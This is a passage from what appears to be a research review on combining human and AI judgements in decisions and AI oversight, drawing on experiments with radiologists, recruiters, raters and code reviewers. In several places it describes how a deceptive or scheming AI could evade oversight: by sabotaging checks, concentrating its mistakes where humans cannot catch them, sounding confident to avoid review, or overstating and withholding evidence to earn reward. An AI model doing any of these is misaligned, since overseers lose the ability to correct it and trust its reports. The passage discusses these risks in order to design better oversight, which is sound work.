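Ignoring the overlap can move a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have the finding and the AI gives a patient a 30% chance of having it. That prediction alone should raise a radiologist's estimate, but a radiologist who has seen a shadow that usually leads the AI to predict 60% should lower theirs. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although the best use of both sources would have lowered them. The AI's uncertain predictions made the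 radiologists less accurate, which cancelled out the gain from its confident predictions that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight can't do such harm by itself, because someone who moves only part of the way toward the AI's advice changes her decision only when she should. The harm comes from ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and her own. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, likewise treat what the AI adds to the human's own knowledge as one of the two main factors in whether its help improves decisions.

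These results suggest that people keep relying on their own view after an AI has advised them. The radiologists gave their own evidence more than three times the weight they gave the AI's, although the AI was better than most of them. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) attribute such under-response more to people's overconfidence in their own evidence than to doubts about the AI. The radiologists varied a lot around these averages, and 48% of them improved with the AI's help.

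### The same weight whatever one knows

A person can also give the AI's advice a reasonable weight on average and still use it badly, if she gives it the same weight whether or not she has information the AI lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naive advice weighting. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products. The manager knows that one of them will be on promotion, which the algorithm doesn't take into account, and correctly predicts 140. She has no extra information about the other and guesses 80. If she averages her number with the algorithm's each time, her final predictions are 120 and 90. She would have done better to add 40 to the algorithm's number for the promotion and leave the other at 100.

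In one experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's using fixed weights, so they followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable private information and not closely enough when they didn't. This raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a further experiment, showing people which factors the algorithm used cut the error by 25%. Steering them away from averaging, so that they departed from the algorithm only because of their private information, cut it by 34%.

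People do adjust how much weight they give advice when they can see who has the better information. Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025), in *Seeing Things Differently*, asked 275 people to estimate how many objects a jar held. Each participant saw the jar from one angle, made an estimate, and then learned an advisor's estimate and viewing angle. Some angles are much better than others. Stacked discs, for example, can be counted from the side but not from above. Participants favoured their own estimates overall, but moved further towards the advisor's when the advisor had the better view.

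Kumar and colleagues told 75 of the participants that the advisor was an AI, although all the estimates came from people. These participants discounted the advice less than those who knew it came from a person. The weight participants gave the advice therefore depended partly on the label and partly on what the advisor could see. This is one of the few experiments to vary what a decider knows about an advisor's information, and people yielded more to a better-informed advisor, as they should. For the engineer, the equivalent of the viewing angle would be a list of what the AI had read, which would show that it hadn't seen the server logs.

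### When the AI flatly disagrees

Many AI tools give a verdict instead of a probability. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to such verdicts in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. In each of 160 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a face and reported how likely it was that the person was over 21. An AI then announced either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. The 377 participants produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs.

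On average, participants moved 7 percentage points towards the AI's verdict. Those who already strongly agreed with it barely moved, and those who had been most confident of the opposite moved furthest. Bayes' rule implies a different pattern. If the AI is right three times in four and says "over 21", someone who had thought this 50% likely should move 25 points, to 75%, while someone who had thought it 5% likely should move only 9 points, to 14%.

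A simple rule fits this behaviour better than the log-odds formula fitted to the radiologists. Under this rule, a person takes "over 21" to mean "above 50%". If her belief is above 50%, she keeps it, and otherwise she moves it part of the way there. The same pattern appeared whether or not Kovach and colleagues had told participants how accurate the AI was.

This result is worrying for an overseer who has a decisive private fact, because a blunt contradiction from the AI might sway her most when she has the best reason to keep her view. But the experiment didn't test that situation directly. Participants had only the photograph to go on, so those who began near 0% or 100% may often have been overconfident, and large changes may have improved their estimates.

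### Yielding for fear of blame

An overseer may also ignore her own evidence without believing that the AI knows more. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models a decider for whom being wrong alone is worse than being wrong with the AI. Suppose 60% of code changes are sound, an engineer's own check is right 80% of the time, and the AI's verdict is right about 75% of the time. She gains 1 for a correct decision, loses 1 for a mistake the AI also made, and loses 3 for a mistake made against the AI's advice.

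If the AI's accuracy is just under 75%, her best policy is to reject a change only when her verdict and the AI's are both "faulty", which makes her right 81% of the time. If the AI's accuracy is just over 75%, she does best for herself by copying its verdict every time, and is right only 75% of the time. For example, when the AI's verdict is "faulty" and her own is "sound", the change is sound two times in three, but rejecting it protects her from the larger penalty. A slight improvement in the AI therefore lowers her accuracy by six points, and the AI's accuracy would have to reach 81% for her to be right as often as before.

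The engineer in this example is a better judge than the AI and knows it, but anyone who saw only her decisions would see complete deference. The drop disappears if she loses the same amount for any mistake, so an organisation that punishes people more for overruling an AI than for following it may be creating the problem.

### Leaving things out when talking to a chatbot

When the AI's advice depends on facts that only the human has, she first needs to tell the AI those facts. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people do this. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Each participant had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be causing the symptoms. Some consulted one of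 three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

| | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
| --- | --- |
| Models given the whole scenario | 95% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 66–73% |
| Final answers of participants who used a model | under 35% |

Participants who had a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than those who did not. The two groups chose the right course of action about equally often.

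Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of these participants later mentioned more symptoms, some because the model asked, and the other nine never did. But missing information explains only part of the poor result. The table shows a larger loss after a model had mentioned a relevant condition than before, because participants often left that condition out of their answers.

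The trial didn't test whether people said less because they thought the AI knew more. Bean and colleagues suggest that patients may not know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask questions. One participant apparently held information back on purpose to check the model's suggestions against it later, which is closer to distrust than deference. Others may have typed little because they were being paid £2.25 to describe an invented illness.

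Participants are also unlikely to have left facts out because they thought the AI already knew them. A chatbot may know far more medicine than its user, but it can't know that her neck is stiff until she says so. In the payment case, by contrast, the engineer could reasonably suppose that an AI which had read every file already knew about the server. A trial could test whether this belief makes people withhold information by telling half of the patients that the chatbot had their medical records, then counting how many facts from those records each half left out. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more and better questions.

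### Looking less because the AI has looked

A person who expects the AI's answer to be good may decide that further checking isn't worth the effort. Suppose 30% of code changes are faulty, and an engineer loses 10 points for a wrong decision and 2 points for a full check, which always shows whether the change is faulty. Without an AI, she would lose 3 points on average by approving a change unchecked, so she checks every change and never makes a wrong decision.

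Now she gets an AI reviewer that is right 85% of the time. When it labels a change faulty, there is a 29% chance that the change is sound, so she still checks. When it labels a change sound, the chance of a fault is only 7%, so her average loss from approving without a check is 0.7, and she approves. Her average loss per change, counting both mistakes and effort, falls from 2 to 1.2. But she now approves a faulty change in 4.5% of all cases, up from none.

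That is worthwhile if the total loss from a mistake is 10. But if she loses 10 and customers lose 100, the unchecked faults harm customers by an average of 4.5 per change, while she saves only 1.3 in effort.

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) analyse a more flexible version in which the decider chooses how thorough a check to buy. The price depends on how much uncertainty the check removes, so someone who is already nearly sure can pay little to settle the matter. They prove that, under this pricing, AI advice never lowers the average quality of decisions on a question with two possible answers. The result doesn't apply to the engineer's example because her check has a fixed price.

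Advice can do harm even under the flexible costs when there are three possible situations. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a doctor chooses whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth +1 to low-risk patients, who are 30% of the total, +3 to severe cases, who are 10%, and −3 to the remaining 60%, for whom it is unsafe. The AI recognises every severe case but can't tell the other two groups apart. If the cost of checking equals the reduction in entropy, measured with natural logarithms, the doctor's best policy gives these results.

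| | Without the AI | With the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk patients treated | 44% | 0% |
| Patients treated although it is unsafe | 1% | 0% |
| Severe cases treated | 86% | 100% |
| Average value to patients | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Doctor's average cost of checking | 0.24 | 0 |

Without the AI, the doctor checks mainly to avoid missing a severe case, and the same checks also find many of the low-risk patients who would benefit from treatment. Once the AI has ruled out a severe case, further checking is no longer worth the doctor's effort, so those low-risk patients go untreated, even though the AI was never wrong and the doctor responded sensibly to it. Chen and colleagues also show that whenever harmful advice is possible, the advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them.

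Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people try less. He had 181 professional recruiters judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, which wasn't obvious from their applications. Ethan Mollick, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), writes that recruiters with a high-quality AI became lazy and careless, missed some brilliant applicants, and made worse decisions than recruiters with a low-quality AI or none.

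Varying the AI's quality comes close to varying what people believe it knows, so this is better evidence about their motive than most experiments provide. But a better AI also makes fewer mistakes for users to notice, which may make them careless whatever they believe about it.

Unlike the recruiters, the radiologists spent about 4% longer on each case when they had the AI's predictions, even though most of them worked for companies that paid by the case. They had to enter a probability for every finding, which may have made it harder to skip the work. Time is only a rough measure of effort, since some of the extra 4% probably went on reading the predictions.

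### Checking an answer and believing it more

More effort might not help if people mainly look for reasons to agree. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias* as part of research on *scalable oversight*, which seeks ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Their 106 participants answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

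Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a last estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, but less so than when it was right, so the research was of some use.

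Some of this growing confidence is reasonable. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes 30% of its wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. Someone who searches and finds no error should become 81% confident, even though this will happen with 70% of the wrong answers. Her confidence in the other 30% drops to zero, so her average confidence in wrong answers falls from 75% to 57%. That average should fall for anyone who judges the value of her searches correctly, but the participants' average rose. Either they read too much into finding no error, or the web was misleading on the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

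The participants' explanations point to the first possibility. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had therefore become surer that it was right. One who couldn't resolve a legal question deferred to GPT-4 because "more often than not, AI is correct". But every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, so the experiment can't show whether they would have searched better without it. The model also dates from 2023, and the participants were laypeople working on specialist questions, whereas an expert might know where to look for a mistake.

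### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Some earlier results had looked more encouraging. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone, which seemed to show that people can question a model and work out when it is wrong.

Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation, that participants may have answered the questions they could and accepted the model's word on the rest. On the factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none. This pattern is only suggestive, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. It didn't appear in a second task about long stories that participants had no time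 to read, where they could rarely have known the answer themselves.

This strategy can beat both parties without anyone checking anything. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the AI is right on a share a of all questions, including the ones she knows. If she answers what she knows and otherwise defers, she will be right on

k + (1 − k)a

of them. With k = 40% and a = 70%, that is 82%. The AI alone scores 70%, and so does the person if she guesses between two options whenever she doesn't know. But she corrects the AI only on questions she could have answered without it, so she catches a share k of its mistakes.

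| Questions the person can answer | AI's accuracy | Accuracy together | AI's mistakes that she catches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 70% | 82% | 40% |
| 10% | 90% | 91% | 10% |
| 1% | 99% | 99% | 1% |

As AI systems improve, people give them harder questions, and k falls. Accuracy keeps rising, so the arrangement appears to improve even though the human contributes almost nothing. She is there to tell good answers from bad ones, but she can no longer do so. She catches even fewer mistakes than the table suggests if the AI's mistakes fall mostly on questions she can't answer, and a deceptive AI could make sure that they all do.

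The strategy also wastes partial knowledge. Knowing about the slow server isn't enough for the engineer to judge whether the change is safe, so she defers to the AI and what she knows doesn't affect the decision.

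## How can human and AI judgements be combined so that neither side's knowledge is lost?

Researchers usually compare a team with its stronger member to find out whether an arrangement uses both parties better than simple deference does. A team shows *complementarity* if it outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone.

### Measuring complementarity

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers to 3,957 questions of the kind an overseer of AI might face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. The table compares this verdict with Claude Sonnet's.

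| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The humans were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right 78.0% of the time, or 12.7 points more often than Sonnet. In general, a perfect choice between two answers beats the better party by

min{P(human right, AI wrong), P(human wrong, AI right)}.

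Teams often can't reach this ceiling. In the earlier example of an 80% decider with a single independent 70% advisor, the advisor is right and the decider wrong in 14% of cases, so a perfect choice between their answers would be right 94% of the time. But there is no way to distinguish these cases from the 24% in which only the decider is right using the two answers alone, so the best rule is still to keep the decider's answer. This team fails the test for complementarity even though both members reported everything they had.

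A team's failure doesn't show that anyone withheld information. A team can also fail because one member's evidence is redundant, or because the decider hears the other side's evidence but gives it the wrong weight, as the radiologists did.

The test also fails to detect some lost knowledge. In the payment case, the AI and the engineer would both have approved the change, which puts the case in the bottom right cell of the table. Even a perfect choice between their verdicts would have been wrong, and only an exchange of facts could have helped. A better standard is the decision that someone with all the evidence would make. Researchers who run hidden-profile experiments can use this standard because they supply the facts themselves, but in ordinary work nobody knows all the relevant facts.

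### How teams have done so far

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, human-AI teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Teams did better than the human alone when the human was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

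The same three researchers now run a version of their review in which AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reported on 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI teams beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the human and the AI. This comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because whichever scored higher in an experiment counts as the better one, and sometimes that is luck. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work. Even so, the results point the same way as the earlier review's.

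Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to improve accuracy by choosing either the human answer or the AI's for each question. The questions covered general knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and deception. On the test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority of human raters 49.9%. Choosing between them by their confidence gave 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that the study was far too small to distinguish from zero. The humans were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and confidence predicted poorly which ones these were. However, the raters were laypeople, and some questions were hard enough to need specialists.

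### Does oversight need complementarity?

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should stay involved in oversight even if AI becomes the better judge overall. (Rishub Jain also led the studies by Xu and Shi.) An AI that checks other AIs may have blind spots that a model in training could learn to exploit, and a team of humans and AIs may be harder to fool. An AI checker might also scheme and sabotage the checking. And because human values change, people have to confirm that an AI still acts in line with them. Even if an AI learned to predict what people would say, someone would still have to check its predictions.

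These are good reasons to want human judgement that differs from the AI's, but weaker reasons to insist on higher average accuracy. The usual test counts every mistake equally, so a reviewer who spoils several good answers and catches one act of sabotage lowers the team's score, even though she may be well worth having. A team could also beat both its members on ordinary questions and still miss every deliberate deception.

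Xu and colleagues find that people and AI notice different things in deception tasks. People were better at spotting attempts to manipulate someone and the familiar signs of fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. But on the tasks where the AI did better, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

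### Recording both judgements first

An easy safeguard is for each side to write down its judgement before seeing the other's. Either side may still defer to the other afterwards, but its first answer stays on record.

Shi and colleagues show how much human knowledge can be lost without such a record. They gave some raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. Overall human accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right by itself and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions it got wrong. The share of all questions on which the humans could have corrected Sonnet therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

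Other raters had help from Google's Gemini, which split each question into parts and filled in its high-confidence answers. Their overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on the questions that Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed this drop. The researchers have no record of assigning raters to these groups at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. They propose asking for the human's judgement first, a remedy they say still needs testing.

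Having the AI record a first answer before it reads the human's view takes one extra run. This would prevent the kind of misleading agreement that left an expert 93% confident when the evidence supported only 71%.

Getting an independent judgement from the human takes much more work than getting one from the AI. The engineer would have to review the whole change unaided, although most developers in Newman and colleagues' survey used AI to understand what they were reviewing. A company could ask for an unaided judgement on one in twenty changes, chosen at random. This would show how often reviewers drop correct objections after reading the AI's comments, but it would preserve the objections only for the sampled changes, and serious faults might be too rare to appear among them.

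### Combining verdicts instead of giving advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a human and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second human who has seen neither verdict breaks the tie.

Let h be the accuracy of each human and a the accuracy of the AI. If all three err independently, the tree is right with probability

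ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah.

The terms are the probabilities that the first human and the AI are both right, that only the first human is right and the second human agrees, and that only the AI is right and the second human agrees. If the humans are 70% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate, the total is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or 82.6%. The rule is equivalent to a majority vote of three, which is why an 80% decider with two 70% advisors reached the same figure.

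The tree overrules the AI only when both humans reject its answer, so the benefit depends on whether people are reliable when the AI is wrong. They often aren't, because a case that misleads an AI may mislead people too. In the table, each human is right 70% of the time overall, but more and more of the AI's mistakes are on cases that people also find hard.

| Human accuracy when the AI is wrong | Human accuracy when the AI is right | Cases needing a second human | Tree is right |
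| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70% | 38% | 82.6% |
| 60% | 72.5% | 34% | 81.2% |
| 50% | 75% | 30% | 80.0% |
| 40% | 77.5% | 26% | 79.2% |

In the third row, the tree does no better than the AI alone, and in the fourth it does worse.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea on ten existing datasets, including ones on skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and fake hotel reviews. They built the trees by pairing up judgements that people had already made without AI. In all ten datasets, the trees were more accurate than people who received the AI's advice, by 4.45 points on average.

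The advantage came from cases where a person and the AI disagreed. People who received advice tended to keep their own answer, and adopted the AI's in only 34% of the cases where it was right. A second human who hadn't seen the advice sided with the AI in 71% of those cases. But when the AI was wrong, the second human rejected its answer 47% of the time, while 80% of people with advice kept their own correct answer.

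The 71% and 47% are close to the third row of the table. On average, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. Always following the AI would therefore settle disagreements correctly in 21% of all cases, about the same as the tree (0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13 ≈ 21). The tree clearly improves on giving people advice, but these averages suggest that it adds little to the AI alone.

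For oversight, the tree has a more serious weakness. It did 10.4 points better than people with advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. By these figures, giving people advice is better if letting an AI's mistake through does more than about three times as much harm as overruling a correct answer, which will often be true when overseeing a dangerous system.

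The tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. An organisation can limit this expense by reserving its best people for breaking ties. The weakest third of participants did 17 points better in a tree with a tie-breaker from the top third than with AI advice.

But the tree combines only verdicts, not the facts behind them. The AI and the engineer would both have approved the payment change, so no second engineer would have looked at it.

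### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

Another way to save human time is to accept the AI's answer when it is confident and send the rest to people. Jain and colleagues tried this when checking the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies. An AI checker was right on 87.7% of them. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer from human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human answers for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold after seeing which ones worked best on these sentences, so the gain may be a little smaller elsewhere.

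The designer must also decide whether people should see the AI's view of the cases they receive. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, show how to answer both questions with one curve, V(x). It gives the share of cases that people judge correctly when they know that the AI puts the chance of "true" at x. Accepting the AI's answer is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so the AI should decide whenever

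max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

The researchers estimated this curve by having people check statements drawn from Wikipedia with help from GPT-4o. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time, so they should decide. When it gave a statement an 81% chance, they were right about 79% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answer. People should decide only when the AI's figure is between 33% and 69%. The researchers tested the resulting policies in a second experiment with 80,000 judgements.

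| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, without the AI's view | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's view | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its view | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its view | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

(The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.)

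Showing people the AI's view made no significant difference in the uncertain cases, so hiding it there does little harm and keeps their judgement independent. A statistical model that combined people's stated probabilities with the AI's was right 75.3% of the time. So in this task, automating the confident cases did nearly as well as combining human and AI judgements could have.

By August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues had also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right 86.4% of the time with web access. People should still decide 13.9% of cases, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points. If people had the final say on everything, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to the newer model's figures as they did to GPT-4o's.

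### When it pays to hide the AI's view

Hiding the AI's view can improve decisions if seeing it makes people careless. Suppose an AI is 50% sure of half of all statements and 90% sure of the rest. People who see the exact figure are right about 62% of the first group and 80% of the second, which averages 71%. If people who know only that the AI's average is 70% check every statement carefully and are right 75% of the time, the AI should withhold the exact figures. Agarwal and colleagues found that people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%, but in their task the information helped more than the reduced effort hurt. The recruiters who became careless with a better AI may be a case where the reduced effort hurt more.

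Overlapping evidence gives a different reason. Suppose an engineer estimates how long a payment server takes to respond from ten equally reliable measurements. An AI has five measurements, four of which she also has. If she treats its estimate as independent and weights the two estimates by their number of measurements, she counts the shared four twice. Her average squared error is then 2% higher than it would be without the AI's estimate. If the AI instead had ten measurements, eight of them shared, the same method would make her average squared error 10% lower than it would be without the AI's estimate.

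Amin and colleagues derive this pattern for the general case. When the overlap is moderate, people who ignore it should see the AI's view only if the AI is strong. When the overlap is very high, it is always best for either the human or the AI to decide alone. But listing the AI's measurements would be better than hiding its estimate, because the engineer could then add the new one to her ten and reduce her error by 9%.

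### What confident automation leaves out

An AI's confidence reflects only the information it has. The reviewer in the payment case could be quite confident that the change is safe because it has no information about the slow server, and the change would then go live without the engineer seeing it. Agarwal and colleagues' participants had no such private information, which may be why automation did so little harm in their case.

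Shi and colleagues found that on harder questions, confidence was too weak a signal for choosing whether to rely on the human or the AI. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the results, the human-AI team averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. Training a smaller model to predict its own mistakes from its internal activity didn't reliably help either.

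Selective automation is even riskier if the AI is deliberately deceptive, since an AI that wants to avoid review need only sound confident. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, analyse a decider whose advisor is honest with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. To protect herself against the worst case, she should take moderate reports at face value and treat extreme ones as if they were less extreme. On a yes-or-no question, she should ignore the advisor if it is less than 50% likely to be honest. Selective automation instead trusts the AI most when its reports are most extreme. Checking a random sample of the confident cases would help, though it would use up some of the time saved.

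### Sharing evidence before conclusions

In the payment case, one person needed to know two facts, and neither a tie-breaker nor a confidence threshold would have brought them together. Each side could instead report its evidence separately from its overall conclusion. The AI would list the missing guard, the engineer would list the slow server, and both could read the combined list before giving their verdicts.

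Jain and colleagues tested one direction of this exchange, from the AI to the human, on the sentences where their AI checker was unsure. Nine groups of raters each saw a different version of its output, and a tenth worked without help. The only version that significantly improved overall accuracy showed the search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Raters who saw this version were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. They did no worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

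Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the AI was right, at about 85%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing arguments, one for each answer, made no clear difference either way. This suggests that people can use an AI's evidence without adopting its mistakes if they don't see its conclusion first.

Accuracy reached 91.3% when a majority of raters with the evidence decided the uncertain sentences and the AI decided the rest, compared with 89.3% for raters without help. Some of this gain probably came from practice. In a later round, the unaided version reached 90.3%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. By then, showing raters the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. So the best arrangement for a new reviewer may no longer be the best for her a few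 months later.

Offering people more suggested answers does not make up for a lack of evidence. Shi and colleagues had Sonnet suggest possible answers to a set of factual questions without web search, and human accuracy fell by 26 points. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters seldom chose the right one, even though the list was in random order. For questions about lying models, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list in such cases chose the right answer.

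Even when evidence is kept separate from conclusions, an AI can mislead with accurate quotations by leaving out the ones that point the other way. Some knowledge is hard to put into a list, such as an experienced engineer's sense that a change looks wrong. The record should therefore include her overall judgement, but separately from the evidence, so that the AI doesn't mistake it for another fact.

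The main drawback is that reviewing the evidence takes a lot of attention. Raters with the evidence got through about 15 sentences an hour, and each sentence needed several raters. A code review could produce hundreds of true but trivial facts, and the missing guard might be sixtieth on the list. Structured protocols avoid this by limiting each side to one or two facts a round, but someone might pick the wrong ones.

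After both sides have written their lists, a second AI could look for combinations that matter and show the engineer the few it finds. In the hidden-profile experiments, language models usually found the answer once they had every fact, whereas people often missed it. The engineer would read only the combinations she was shown, but she would depend on the second AI to notice the ones that matter.

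### Paying an AI for what it adds

All these arrangements work around an AI's habits. Training might change the habits themselves, by rewarding an AI for how much its report improves on what the decider already had. Amin and colleagues define the relevant quantity. Let v(H) be the value of the human's information, meaning how much it would reduce the expected loss from a decision if she used it perfectly, and v(H, A) the value of the human's and the AI's information together. The AI then adds

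v(A | H) = v(H, A) − v(H).

The value an AI adds to a human's judgement can differ greatly from its value on its own. In one example, one patient in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent. One alarm means only a 6.5% chance of disease, while two mean an 83% chance. If 6.5% is too low to justify treatment, the AI has no value on its own, but the doctor can't justify treating anyone without it. By contrast, an AI that mostly repeats what the doctor can see on an X-ray scores well on its own but adds almost nothing.

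In training, one could record the decider's forecast before and after the AI's report and pay

log(probability she gave the true outcome after) − log(probability she gave it before).

This is the market scoring rule with the decider's forecasts in place of prices. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of double charging at 10%, and the AI's report about the missing guard raises it to 90%. If a test then charges a customer twice, the AI earns 2.20. It earns nothing for telling her that the server is slow, because she already knew that. If it had raised her forecast from 10% to 90% for a change that turned out to be safe, it would lose 2.20.

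Such a reward would penalise an AI for assuming that an expert already knows something she doesn't. But the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, so an AI rewarded for improving their forecasts would learn to overstate its evidence almost fourfold. People might eventually notice and discount its reports further. If the AI could report several times, it might also hold facts back at first, like a trader with several turns. The trainer also has to know the true outcome. If people supply it after reading the AI's report, the AI is rewarded for persuading them, whether or not the report is right.

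The closest experiments are Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, in which learning agents were rewarded according to how much they improved a forecast and learned to supply useful information. Those agents were simple programs, and no person had to read their reports, so the simulations don't show whether the same reward would teach a language model to volunteer the right fact to a human expert.

Collecting the data would be slow. If each judgement takes four minutes, 10,000 training examples, each with a forecast before and after the report, would take more than 1,300 hours of human work. Another language model could act as the decider with much less human work, but it would have only the information in its prompt and training. Training against it would teach the AI to supply information that other models lack, and the engineer may lack different information.
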